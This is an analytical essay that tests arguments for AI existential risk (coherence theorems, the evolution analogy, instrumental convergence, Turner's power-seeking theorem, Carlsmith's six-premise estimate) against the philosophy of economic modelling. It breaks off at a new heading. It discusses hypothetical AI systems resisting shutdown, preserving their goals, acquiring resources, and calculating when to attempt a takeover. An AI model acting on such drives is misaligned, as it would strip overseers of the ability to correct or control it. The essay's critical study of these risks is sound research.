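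Examining an assumption requires knowing what its user means by it. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A **negligibility assumption** is the claim that some factor has too little effect to matter. A **domain assumption** specifies where the theory applies. A **heuristic assumption** is a simplification that makes the reasoning easier to develop and is usually meant to be dropped later.

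Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, illustrates the difference with the assumption that a country has no foreign trade. Taken literally, it is false almost everywhere. An economist who uses it may mean that trade has a negligible effect on whatever she is predicting. This could be true, and is more likely to be for inflation in the United States than in Finland, which depends more on trade. Or she may mean that the model applies only to countries with little or no trade, and then she has to check that the country she is studying is one of them. Or she may be starting with a simple model and planning to add trade later.

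Calling an assumption a first step is the weakest way to justify it. Mäki notes that such a claim can be true simply because later versions of the model drop the assumption, which is not evidence about how the economy works. If nobody has built a later version yet, the economist is only promising to drop the assumption. Mäki similarly notes that a model with no foreign trade may be an excellent way to introduce students to economics whether or not trade matters.

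Musgrave also conjectured that people move between these uses under criticism without noticing. They first claim that a factor is negligible. When a critic shows that it isn't, they claim that the theory covers only cases where the factor is absent, and later that the assumption was only a convenient starting point. Each change can be reasonable, but the theory supports less after each one.

### Do capable agents maximise a utility function?

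A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The idea that capable agents will act as if they were maximising one draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to outcomes $o_1, o_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and it requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

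- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of getting C instead is added to both.

For any agent that meets all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$.

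The theorem doesn't show that capable agents will meet its conditions, so proponents use **coherence arguments** to support that claim. Shah describes these arguments in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. They hold that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. For example, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again and three fewer pennies. A very capable agent presumably wouldn't let this happen, so it should behave like an expected utility maximiser. Friedman's argument about firms has the same structure, with bankruptcy in place of the lost pennies.

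The argument doesn't show that an agent's preferences must be complete. Suppose an agent owns a violin and can't rank it against a certain painting, or rank the painting against the same violin with a scratch on it. It could swap the violin for the painting and then the painting for the scratched violin, ending up worse off with nothing in return. But it could avoid this by refusing anything it considers worse than something it has already given up. It could follow that rule without ever ranking violins against paintings, so no single utility function would represent its preferences.

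Shah's more basic objection is that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. A machine that only beeps once a minute perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it does so and 0 to every other history. Even the agent that paid three pennies to get back to C might have valued the round trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

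The claim that an agent maximises some utility function is true of every agent, so it predicts nothing and fails Friedman's own test. Its defenders have to add premises before anyone can ask whether those premises are true. Friedman's critics raised a different problem, since his claim about the billiard player does predict where the player will aim but is false as a description of his thoughts.

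### Premises that make the claim informative

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's reasoning is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to supply a connection is to limit what the utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent in a world without chance whose utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time, and not on how the agent got there.

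Restricting an agent to caring only about final states rules out much behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can reach both a north and a south depot from either the station or the harbour. It goes north when it starts from the station and south when it starts from the harbour, and the final states differ only in which depot it ends at. If it cares only about the final state and prefers one depot to the other, one of these choices was a mistake, but neither has to be a mistake if it can also care about the route.

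The restricted claim is informative, but it may not be true of real AI. An assistant that refuses to lie whatever the consequences cares about its own conduct as well as the final state. It could be very capable and perfectly consistent, but the restricted theorem wouldn't apply to it. Nor is an agent necessarily dangerous because it cares only about final states. A robot that wants only to be at the north depot this evening has little use for more power than it needs to get there. The classic argument also depends on the agent having goals it could serve better with almost unlimited resources.

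In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker conclusion that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. This is a claim about a tendency, so its importance depends on how strong the pressure is. Friedman's firms are under pressure because they lose customers to rivals if they price badly. An AI with inconsistent preferences is under pressure only if someone offers it a series of trades that would lose it money, or if it or its developers notice the inconsistency and have a reason to remove it.

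Using Musgrave's distinctions, the claim that a superintelligence would maximise a utility function over outcomes can mean any of the following.

| Kind of assumption | What it means here | What would show that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Departures from perfect maximisation are too small to affect the danger | The departures stay large in very capable AI, or small ones remove most of the danger |
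| Domain | The argument covers only AI that ranks outcomes consistently and acts on the ranking | Developers reach superhuman ability with AI of another kind |
| Heuristic | The perfect maximiser is a first model, to be replaced by a realistic one | The danger disappears in the realistic model, or nobody produces one |

Someone who argues that a superintelligence will be dangerous because it will be coherent needs the negligibility version. Simon suggested a principle that might support it, "continuity of approximation". It says that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the theory's conclusions will be approximately right. But whether an AI is close enough depends on the conclusion. An AI that stops working once a result is good enough might be hard to tell from a perfect maximiser on ordinary tasks, where both do the job and stop. But it would have far less reason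 than the maximiser to take over the world to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

If a critic notes that today's chatbots have inconsistent preferences, a defender may answer that the argument was only about much more capable systems. That answer makes consistent preferences a domain assumption, and the defender then has to show that companies will build such systems. MIRI's argument that long, difficult tasks require goals is reasonable, but it rests on what those tasks demand, and no coherence theorem supports it.

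Researchers could test the claim by its predictions, as Friedman would have wanted. They could infer a utility function over outcomes from some of a system's choices and use it to predict the system's choices in quite different situations. If these predictions became more accurate as systems became more capable, that would support the negligibility version. If systems became excellent at long tasks while their choices still depended mostly on the wording of a request or on habits from training, the as-if description would have failed.

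### Evolution and gradient descent

Coherence arguments don't specify what an AI would want, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw on evolution for that. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that reach later generations, including copies passed on by relatives. It produced people who can understand this standard but don't live by it, since they use contraception and eat ice cream. On a podcast, Yudkowsky summed up the lesson as optimising for one thing on the outside and getting "a different thing on the inside".

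Gradient descent also selects for performance, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce minds that pursue something other than what their developers trained them for. Barnett and colleagues quote them as saying that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match human ones, however developers train it.

The analogy between evolution and gradient descent depends on a negligibility assumption, namely that their many differences don't affect whether a system comes to want what it was selected for. Barnett and colleagues deny this because natural selection changes only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a neural network. They argue that the network could easily pick up quirks that are hard to predict from the first algorithm's objective, and that this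 would reveal little about networks that developers train directly.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who at the time put the chance of doom at around 5%, develops the objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He matches the parts of human learning with those of machine learning:

| Role | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
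| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Neural activity | Activations |

Evolution worked on the top row, and gradient descent works on the middle row. Pope infers that modern people's brains, which develop in the modern world, are fresh training runs on different data, not systems trained in the ancestral environment that behave differently in a new one. People whose brains reward them for eating sugar and fat, and who grow up with ice cream, unsurprisingly come to like it. The worry about AI is instead that a single system, once trained, will behave well under supervision and badly without it.

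Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions that are themselves trained, and don't know exactly what these functions reward. He also points out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have selected for brains that formed values around it. An AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

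### Can the analogy survive these differences?

Yudkowsky knows that the genome is small, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that natural selection finds simpler solutions because it has to pass everything through a narrow "information bottleneck", and he expects gradient descent to do something weirder. Pope answers that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity, and that the comparison is probably invalid because evolution tuned a learning process, while gradient descent tunes the learned system itself. Whoever is right about simplicity, Yudkowsky's reply weakens the analogy between evolution and gradient descent. If the bottleneck matters as much as he thinks, the difference between the two isn't negligible, and human evolution is a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce.

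A better answer to the point about parameters is that, although gradient descent can adjust all of them, it does so according to a score for what the network does. If two networks with different goals would behave identically throughout training, they get the same score, so the score doesn't favour either. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument when they write that many possible goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that these goals "generalize in very different ways".

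Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Bringing cookies is consistent with many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. This is a fair objection to treating every possible goal as equally likely. However, people trust the coworker partly because they have long experience with other people, whose motives are much like their own. The dispute is over whether AI deserves a similar presumption of good motives.

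Pope offers some evidence that it does. Researchers have joined parts of networks from separate training runs, and have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 quantities. Both results suggest that similar training produces networks much more alike than the number of possible networks would lead one to expect. Because developers also train AI largely on human writing, Pope expects it to be more like people than Yudkowsky does. But the results concern how networks represent information and classify images, and two systems could represent the world in the same way and still have different goals.

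His point about fresh training runs is also limited to systems that stop learning before people use them. If developers let an AI keep learning from rewards after release, it will be more like a person who grew up without ice cream and then encountered it, and the developers will have to keep the new rewards from teaching it new aims.

The critics' own analogy also assumes that the differences between the things it compares are negligible. Barnett and colleagues compare AI training to a child learning her culture's view of moneylending. But the child starts with reward circuits that evolution built, and Pope agrees that such circuits influence the values people learn, though they don't set them directly. If a child adopts her parents' morals partly because people are born wanting approval, a network without that desire might learn what its trainers approve of without coming to care about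 it.

Defenders of the evolution analogy can weaken their claim in the ways Musgrave described. They might say that the analogy applies only to training that rewards behaviour without controlling the goals behind it, but then they have to show that companies train AI this way. Or they might say that it is only an introduction for readers who know little about neural networks. It may well be a good introduction, but the argument then has to rest on an account of gradient descent itself.

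The comparison that Barnett and colleagues draw also suggests an experiment. Researchers could train some networks directly on an objective. For others, they could select only the learning rule and the rewards, as evolution did, and let each network learn from those. They could then put both groups in new conditions and see which still pursued the objective. If only the directly trained networks did, the difference between evolution and gradient descent would not be negligible, and the analogy would fail. If both groups drifted from the objective about equally, the critics' main objection would fail. Without the analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that training can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour.

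## Claims about tendencies, and the step to a probability

An argument can have true assumptions and still show only that some cause pushes towards an outcome. John Stuart Mill thought most of economics was like this. In an 1836 essay on its method, he wrote that economists reason from a few causes, chiefly people's desire for wealth, and leave out many others. Their conclusions hold if nothing else interferes, and otherwise describe only a tendency.

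Mill said the real law is that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall. A floating balloon would be an exception to the claim that all heavy bodies fall, but it fits Mill's law because gravity pulls on it even while the air holds it up. Physicists can predict whether the balloon will rise because they can measure both forces and add them. Mill thought social causes mostly combine in the same way, but economists can seldom list them all, let alone measure them.

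The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), calls a cause's stable power to produce an effect a **capacity**. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though some headaches persist. One cause can have opposing capacities. Cartwright gives Germund Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills, which can cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. A doctor who knows both facts still can't tell whether the pill will lead to more clots or fewer in a particular group of women, because that depends on how strong each effect is and how many of the women would otherwise become pregnant.

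It seems that people could excuse any failure of a law that holds only "other things being equal". Hausman's *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992) sets four conditions for accepting such a law. It has to be a generalisation that could be a law and not a coincidence. It has to be reliable, meaning usually right once people allow for known interference. Adding specific qualifications should make it more reliable, and when it fails, people should usually be able to find out what interfered.

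Suppose a shop raises the price of umbrellas and sells more. The owner can still believe that higher prices reduce sales if rain that week explains the increase. But weather records have to confirm the rain, and sales in equally wet weeks should be lower when the price is higher. The claim that AI systems seek resources unless something stops them needs the same kind of check whenever an AI leaves resources alone.

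### Showing that something could happen

Some models show only that a cause can produce an outcome. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of segregation that can be run with coins on a chequered board. Two kinds of coin represent two groups of people, and some squares are empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a little over a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square that meets this condition. The board usually ends up with large blocks of one kind, although the rule represents people who would accept being in a minority among their neighbours.

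The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation. It doesn't show that such preferences caused the segregation in Chicago, where landlords and lenders also discriminated and the two groups had different incomes. Schelling set these causes aside to study one. Finding out how much each contributed would take surveys of what residents wanted and records of who moved and whom the banks turned down.

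The economist Robert Sugden asked in *Credible Worlds* (2000) how people can learn about a city from a board of coins. He answered that the model describes an imaginary world that could be real, given what people know about how the actual world works. Economists then reason from it to real cities much as they would from one real city to another. Their inference is stronger if the result still holds when the shape of the board and the rules for moving are changed. But even a result that holds under all of these changes doesn't show what the residents of Chicago wanted.

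Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable is a model of this kind. If every step in it is credible, it shows one way an AI could take over, which refutes the claim that no such way exists. It doesn't show how often events would go that way.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Instrumental convergence is the main tendency claim about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy more computing power. If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess in future, so it has a reason to prevent that. These tendencies all follow from the chess goal alone. Omohundro called them "drives" and said they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design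 unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in a 2012 paper. He argued that things such as survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the inference does not follow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, if an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring an empire first would delay the milk.

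A defender could reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the AI's desires. This is only partly convincing. What counts as a cost does depend on desires, but a more capable agent should work faster and fail less often, whatever it wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument for catastrophe needs more than Bostrom's conclusion. Even if many agents would pursue power, the argument must also show that they would seek enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI might have scruples too, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that it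 would give them up for power.

A small calculation shows how much the usefulness of power leaves open. Suppose an AI could try to seize power. Compared with carrying on as it is, success would be worth $G$ to it and failure would cost it $L$. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and maximises expected value, it tries only when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

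Instrumental convergence implies that $G$ is above zero for most goals. If $G$ and $L$ are equal, the AI attempts a takeover once its chance of success passes 50%. If $L$ is nine times $G$, it waits for 90%. Reluctance to harm people would reduce $G$, perhaps below zero, in which case the AI would never try. The same drive can therefore lead to a takeover or to no attempt, depending on how content the AI already is and how well people can defend themselves.

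This fits Tarsney's conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the convergence claim contains some truth but may predict little. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The power-seeking theorem

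Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room where it can stay in whichever of two states it likes. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of these, and entering the room is best in four. Changing the numbers can't reverse the result, because whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with that of one of the states in the room makes entering the room best. With a thousand final states in the room and all the rewards different,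 shutting down would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to much more complex environments. If the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. The theorem has further conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future will tend to avoid it.

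They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to get from it, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $\gamma$ is how much the agent values reward at each step relative to the step before. The fraction keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must stay there whatever the reward is. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and with $k$ states to choose from, the power is $k/(k+1)$.

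By this formula, an agent with a thousand options already has a power of 0.999, so a million more could add at most 0.001. If the agent had to take a 1% risk of being shut down to get them, it would on average lose about five times as much as it gained. Rewards without an upper limit could make the extra options worth far more. But the theorem is about how many reward functions favour an action, not how strongly they favour it.

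### What the theorem assumes about real systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent differs from real ones. Its environments are finite and it always knows which state it is in, whereas in most real tasks an agent can't observe everything. Trained systems are also rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removes the requirement of optimality and covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes. It still counts the settings that would lead to power-seeking without estimating how likely developers are to produce them.

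The biggest obstacle to applying the theorem is that it counts arrangements, and "four arrangements out of six" becomes a probability of two thirds only if all six are equally likely. If developers who want shutdown to be the most rewarding state succeed in making it so 95% of the time, the probability that their agent avoids shutdown is 5%, and the theorem is still true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

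Thorstad makes the same point with the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, or commit blackmail or murder. Most of these options are crimes, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't mean that the person only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. The proportion of rearrangements would matter if training chose an AI's values almost at random, but the theorem doesn't model training, so whether this happens has to be established separately.

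In another of Thorstad's examples, developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that the states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. I think this is a serious objection to counting states but leaves Omohundro's argument intact, because a robot that wants to play chess has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off.

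Gallow tested the convergence claim by supposing that an AI's desires are random. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy them, and how much the AI likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. In a single choice between two actions, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are certain, because it values an action that could lead to many different worlds at the average of how much it likes each of them, and that average is rarely extreme.

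Suppose one action leads to a known world and two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the AI chooses the action with the known outcome about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow also proves that with three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than 50%.

Gallow finds that an AI making several choices in sequence is biased towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. On keeping desires unchanged, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

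Assuming random desires may understate the danger, though. An AI with random desires is as likely to dislike having resources as to like it. An AI that wants to win at chess or make a company profitable doesn't care about resources in themselves, but can use them. Developers will train AI to pursue useful goals like these, so the case for convergence is stronger for deliberately trained AI than for Gallow's random one. That case depends on what training produces, which neither the theorem nor the random model describes.

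### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to get from this tendency to a probability. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could do by gaining power over people. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table gives the figures of an imaginary reader who is somewhat more worried.

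| Premise | 2021 estimate | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 60% |
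| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 20%** |

Each figure in the last column is at most 20 points higher than the one beside it, but the final answer is almost four times as high. Carlsmith found the same sensitivity. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood and the considerations that came to mind. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

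Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth premises. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about what might counteract it. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because smaller accidents may come first and prompt people to act, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The fifth could be false because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, falls far short of ending human control.

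The first two premises are that companies will be able to build such AI and will have strong reasons to. Someone who now accepts both as certain and keeps the other four figures gets about 10%. That is close to a forecast of what happens if such AI is built. It separates disagreement about how fast AI is progressing from disagreement about whether AI is dangerous, though not completely, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe and so should also raise the third figure.

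### Do many stages make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky objects to this style of estimate, which he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

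Yudkowsky finds three faults in estimates of this kind. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they don't adjust the probability enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

The first fault can be very large. Imagine that six stages each have an 80% chance in a "hard" world and a 20% chance in an "easy" one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each stage considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The right answer is

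$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^6) \approx 13\%,$$

which is over eight times as high. Five successes in a row would be almost conclusive evidence that the world is hard, so the sixth stage would then have a chance of nearly 80%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the objection to the 5% estimate. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ stages, their answer tends towards 1 in $2^n$, or about 1.5% for six stages. Carlsmith had already acknowledged the problem and offered a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. But three probabilities near 50% still multiply to only about 12.5%, and Soares suspects that the 5% comes mostly from the method.

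Soares also points out that a different choice of stages can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive: at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that this holds only if humanity needs all three, and that it might well survive with two.

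Carlsmith's broader reply is that some arguments do have many parts. The chance that someone wins the lottery and soon afterwards gets struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and multiplying is the right way to see why. When one underlying factor makes several stages more likely, a good analysis should make that factor a separate premise. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who said its top forecasters also multiplied stages all the time. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had called a ridiculous example, replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy, and one failed forecast about Trump is indeed a small sample.

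The method doesn't always give a low answer either. Soares assigned the same six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. With three premises he got 77%, and he thinks both figures are somewhat too low. Using three premises instead of six raised his answer by eight points, but he and Carlsmith differ by more than 60 points on the same six. Most of that gap comes from the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain an AI that had already done great damage.

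### What a mechanism supports without a number

Someone who accepts every step of Omohundro's argument can conclude that a capable AI with an ordinary goal could have a reason to resist shutdown, and that developers who want it to accept shutdown should take steps to ensure it does. That is enough to justify looking for and testing countermeasures. The argument doesn't favour an estimate of 69% over one of 5%, because both allow for that tendency.

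Assigning a probability to the fourth premise requires evidence about AI and the people who use it. Researchers would need to know how often a given training method produces goals that extend far beyond the task, how an AI's willingness to break rules changes as its chance of success rises, and how often monitoring catches the rule-breaking. They would also need to know whether safeguards fail independently. If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they always miss the same attempts.

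The fifth premise depends more on how societies respond to disasters. Soares expects very few accidents serious enough to alarm everyone but too small to kill everyone, and thinks governments would waste the warning anyway, as he believes they did after COVID-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, drew strong reactions. Each reasons from one or two cases. Researchers would get a better starting estimate by listing technological disasters without regard to how governments responded, then recording which ones led to lasting restrictions. They would then have to adjust the estimate because an AI, unlike a damaged reactor, might try to prevent the response.

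## Predicting the outcome without the path or the date

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence by current methods, but they don't say when anyone will build one or how it would kill people. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the date or the route. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about when this can be true.

### Popper on prediction and prophecy

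The philosopher of science Karl Popper distinguished conditional predictions from prophecies. A conditional prediction says that if X happens, Y will happen, such as "if someone keeps heating this sealed boiler, it will burst". A prophecy says only that Y will happen. Popper drew the distinction to attack what he called historicism, and Marx was one of his main targets. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) quotes his definition of historicism as an approach that treats historical prediction as the main aim of the social sciences and hopes to achieve it by finding the "laws" or "trends" behind history.

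According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought long-range prophecies were justified only for systems like the solar system, which is almost isolated, hardly changes and repeats the same motions. To get from "if X, then Y" to "Y will happen", a forecaster also has to know that X will happen and that nothing will interfere. Astronomers can know this about eclipses because the solar system has those features. Popper thought modern society doesn't, and that historicism owed its appeal to the expectation that a science of society could predict revolutions as astronomy predicts eclipses.

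The thesis that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence is conditional, so it isn't a prophecy in Popper's sense. Yudkowsky's remark that Kevin Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI is unconditional, so it is much closer to one. But even a conditional prediction needs a law or something similar to connect an event with its predicted outcome, and Popper warned against using a trend for this. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, and people who extrapolate one often forget to ask what they are.

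### Hayek's pattern predictions

In his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that even when a system is too complex for anyone to know all the relevant facts, a science can often predict a pattern, meaning the kind of result to expect without its details. Someone who scatters iron filings around a magnet can predict that they will form curved chains, but not where any particular filing will end up. Evolutionary theory doesn't predict which species will appear next, but it does rule out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

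Hayek insisted that a pattern prediction must still be refutable, but accepted that it is harder to refute than a detailed one because it rules out less. The prediction that "everyone dies" does well by this standard because it is specific about the outcome. It leaves out nearly all the details but still rules out every future in which anyone survives.

### Melting ice and losing at chess

Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples to defend predicting an outcome without predicting its path or date. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, someone who plays against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

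These examples show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. So critics are wrong to dismiss the danger only because nobody can describe exactly how an AI would take over. But in both examples, people have a particular reason to think the outcome is easier to predict.

Physics explains why we can predict that the ice will melt. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and a gram of water gives up about 4.2 joules for each degree it cools. If someone puts 20 grams of ice into 200 grams of water at 80°C, all of it melts and the water ends up at about 65°C. If they put 200 grams of ice into 200 grams of water at 20°C, and no heat gets in from outside, only about 50 grams melt. So even the prediction that ice melts in warm water is true only for some quantities, and we can use the same law that supports it to work out when it fails.

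For chess, the reason is a long record. Players' ratings summarise their past results, and a player rated $D$ points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the available points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A chess player rated 1,000 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 99.7%. But the chess engine Stockfish earned its record in games that began with equal forces. If it had only its king left, it couldn't beat a beginner, because a king can't deliver checkmate alone.

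### What would play the part of the law?

The argument about superintelligence predicts both that the AI would get what it wants and that people would not survive the result. The chess example supports only the first prediction. Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, so players already know that it is programmed to win.

Nobody has a rating system that predicts who will win conflicts in the world at large. The nearest thing to a record is humans' treatment of other animals, many of which they drove to extinction without particularly meaning to. That is a real precedent for a more intelligent species getting its way. But it comes from a single species, whose power grew over thousands of years through the work of billions of individuals, and rats and cockroaches have benefited from it. It also doesn't show how large an AI's advantage in intelligence would have to be to make up for starting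 with no factories, no army and no legal control of the computers it runs on.

The prediction about goals is more like the prediction that the ice will melt. For a given amount of energy, vastly more arrangements of the molecules in the glass are entirely liquid than contain an ice cube. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that very few of the goals an AI might have would let people survive. Physicists can predict melting from their count because they treat every arrangement as equally likely, an assumption that experiments on many materials have supported. But nobody has measured how likely training is to produce each possible goal, which is also a gap in Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking.

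Even with these examples, Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that this outcome is one of the predictable ones. They can do that only with evidence about training and about how far intelligence leads to power.

### The bet on metal prices

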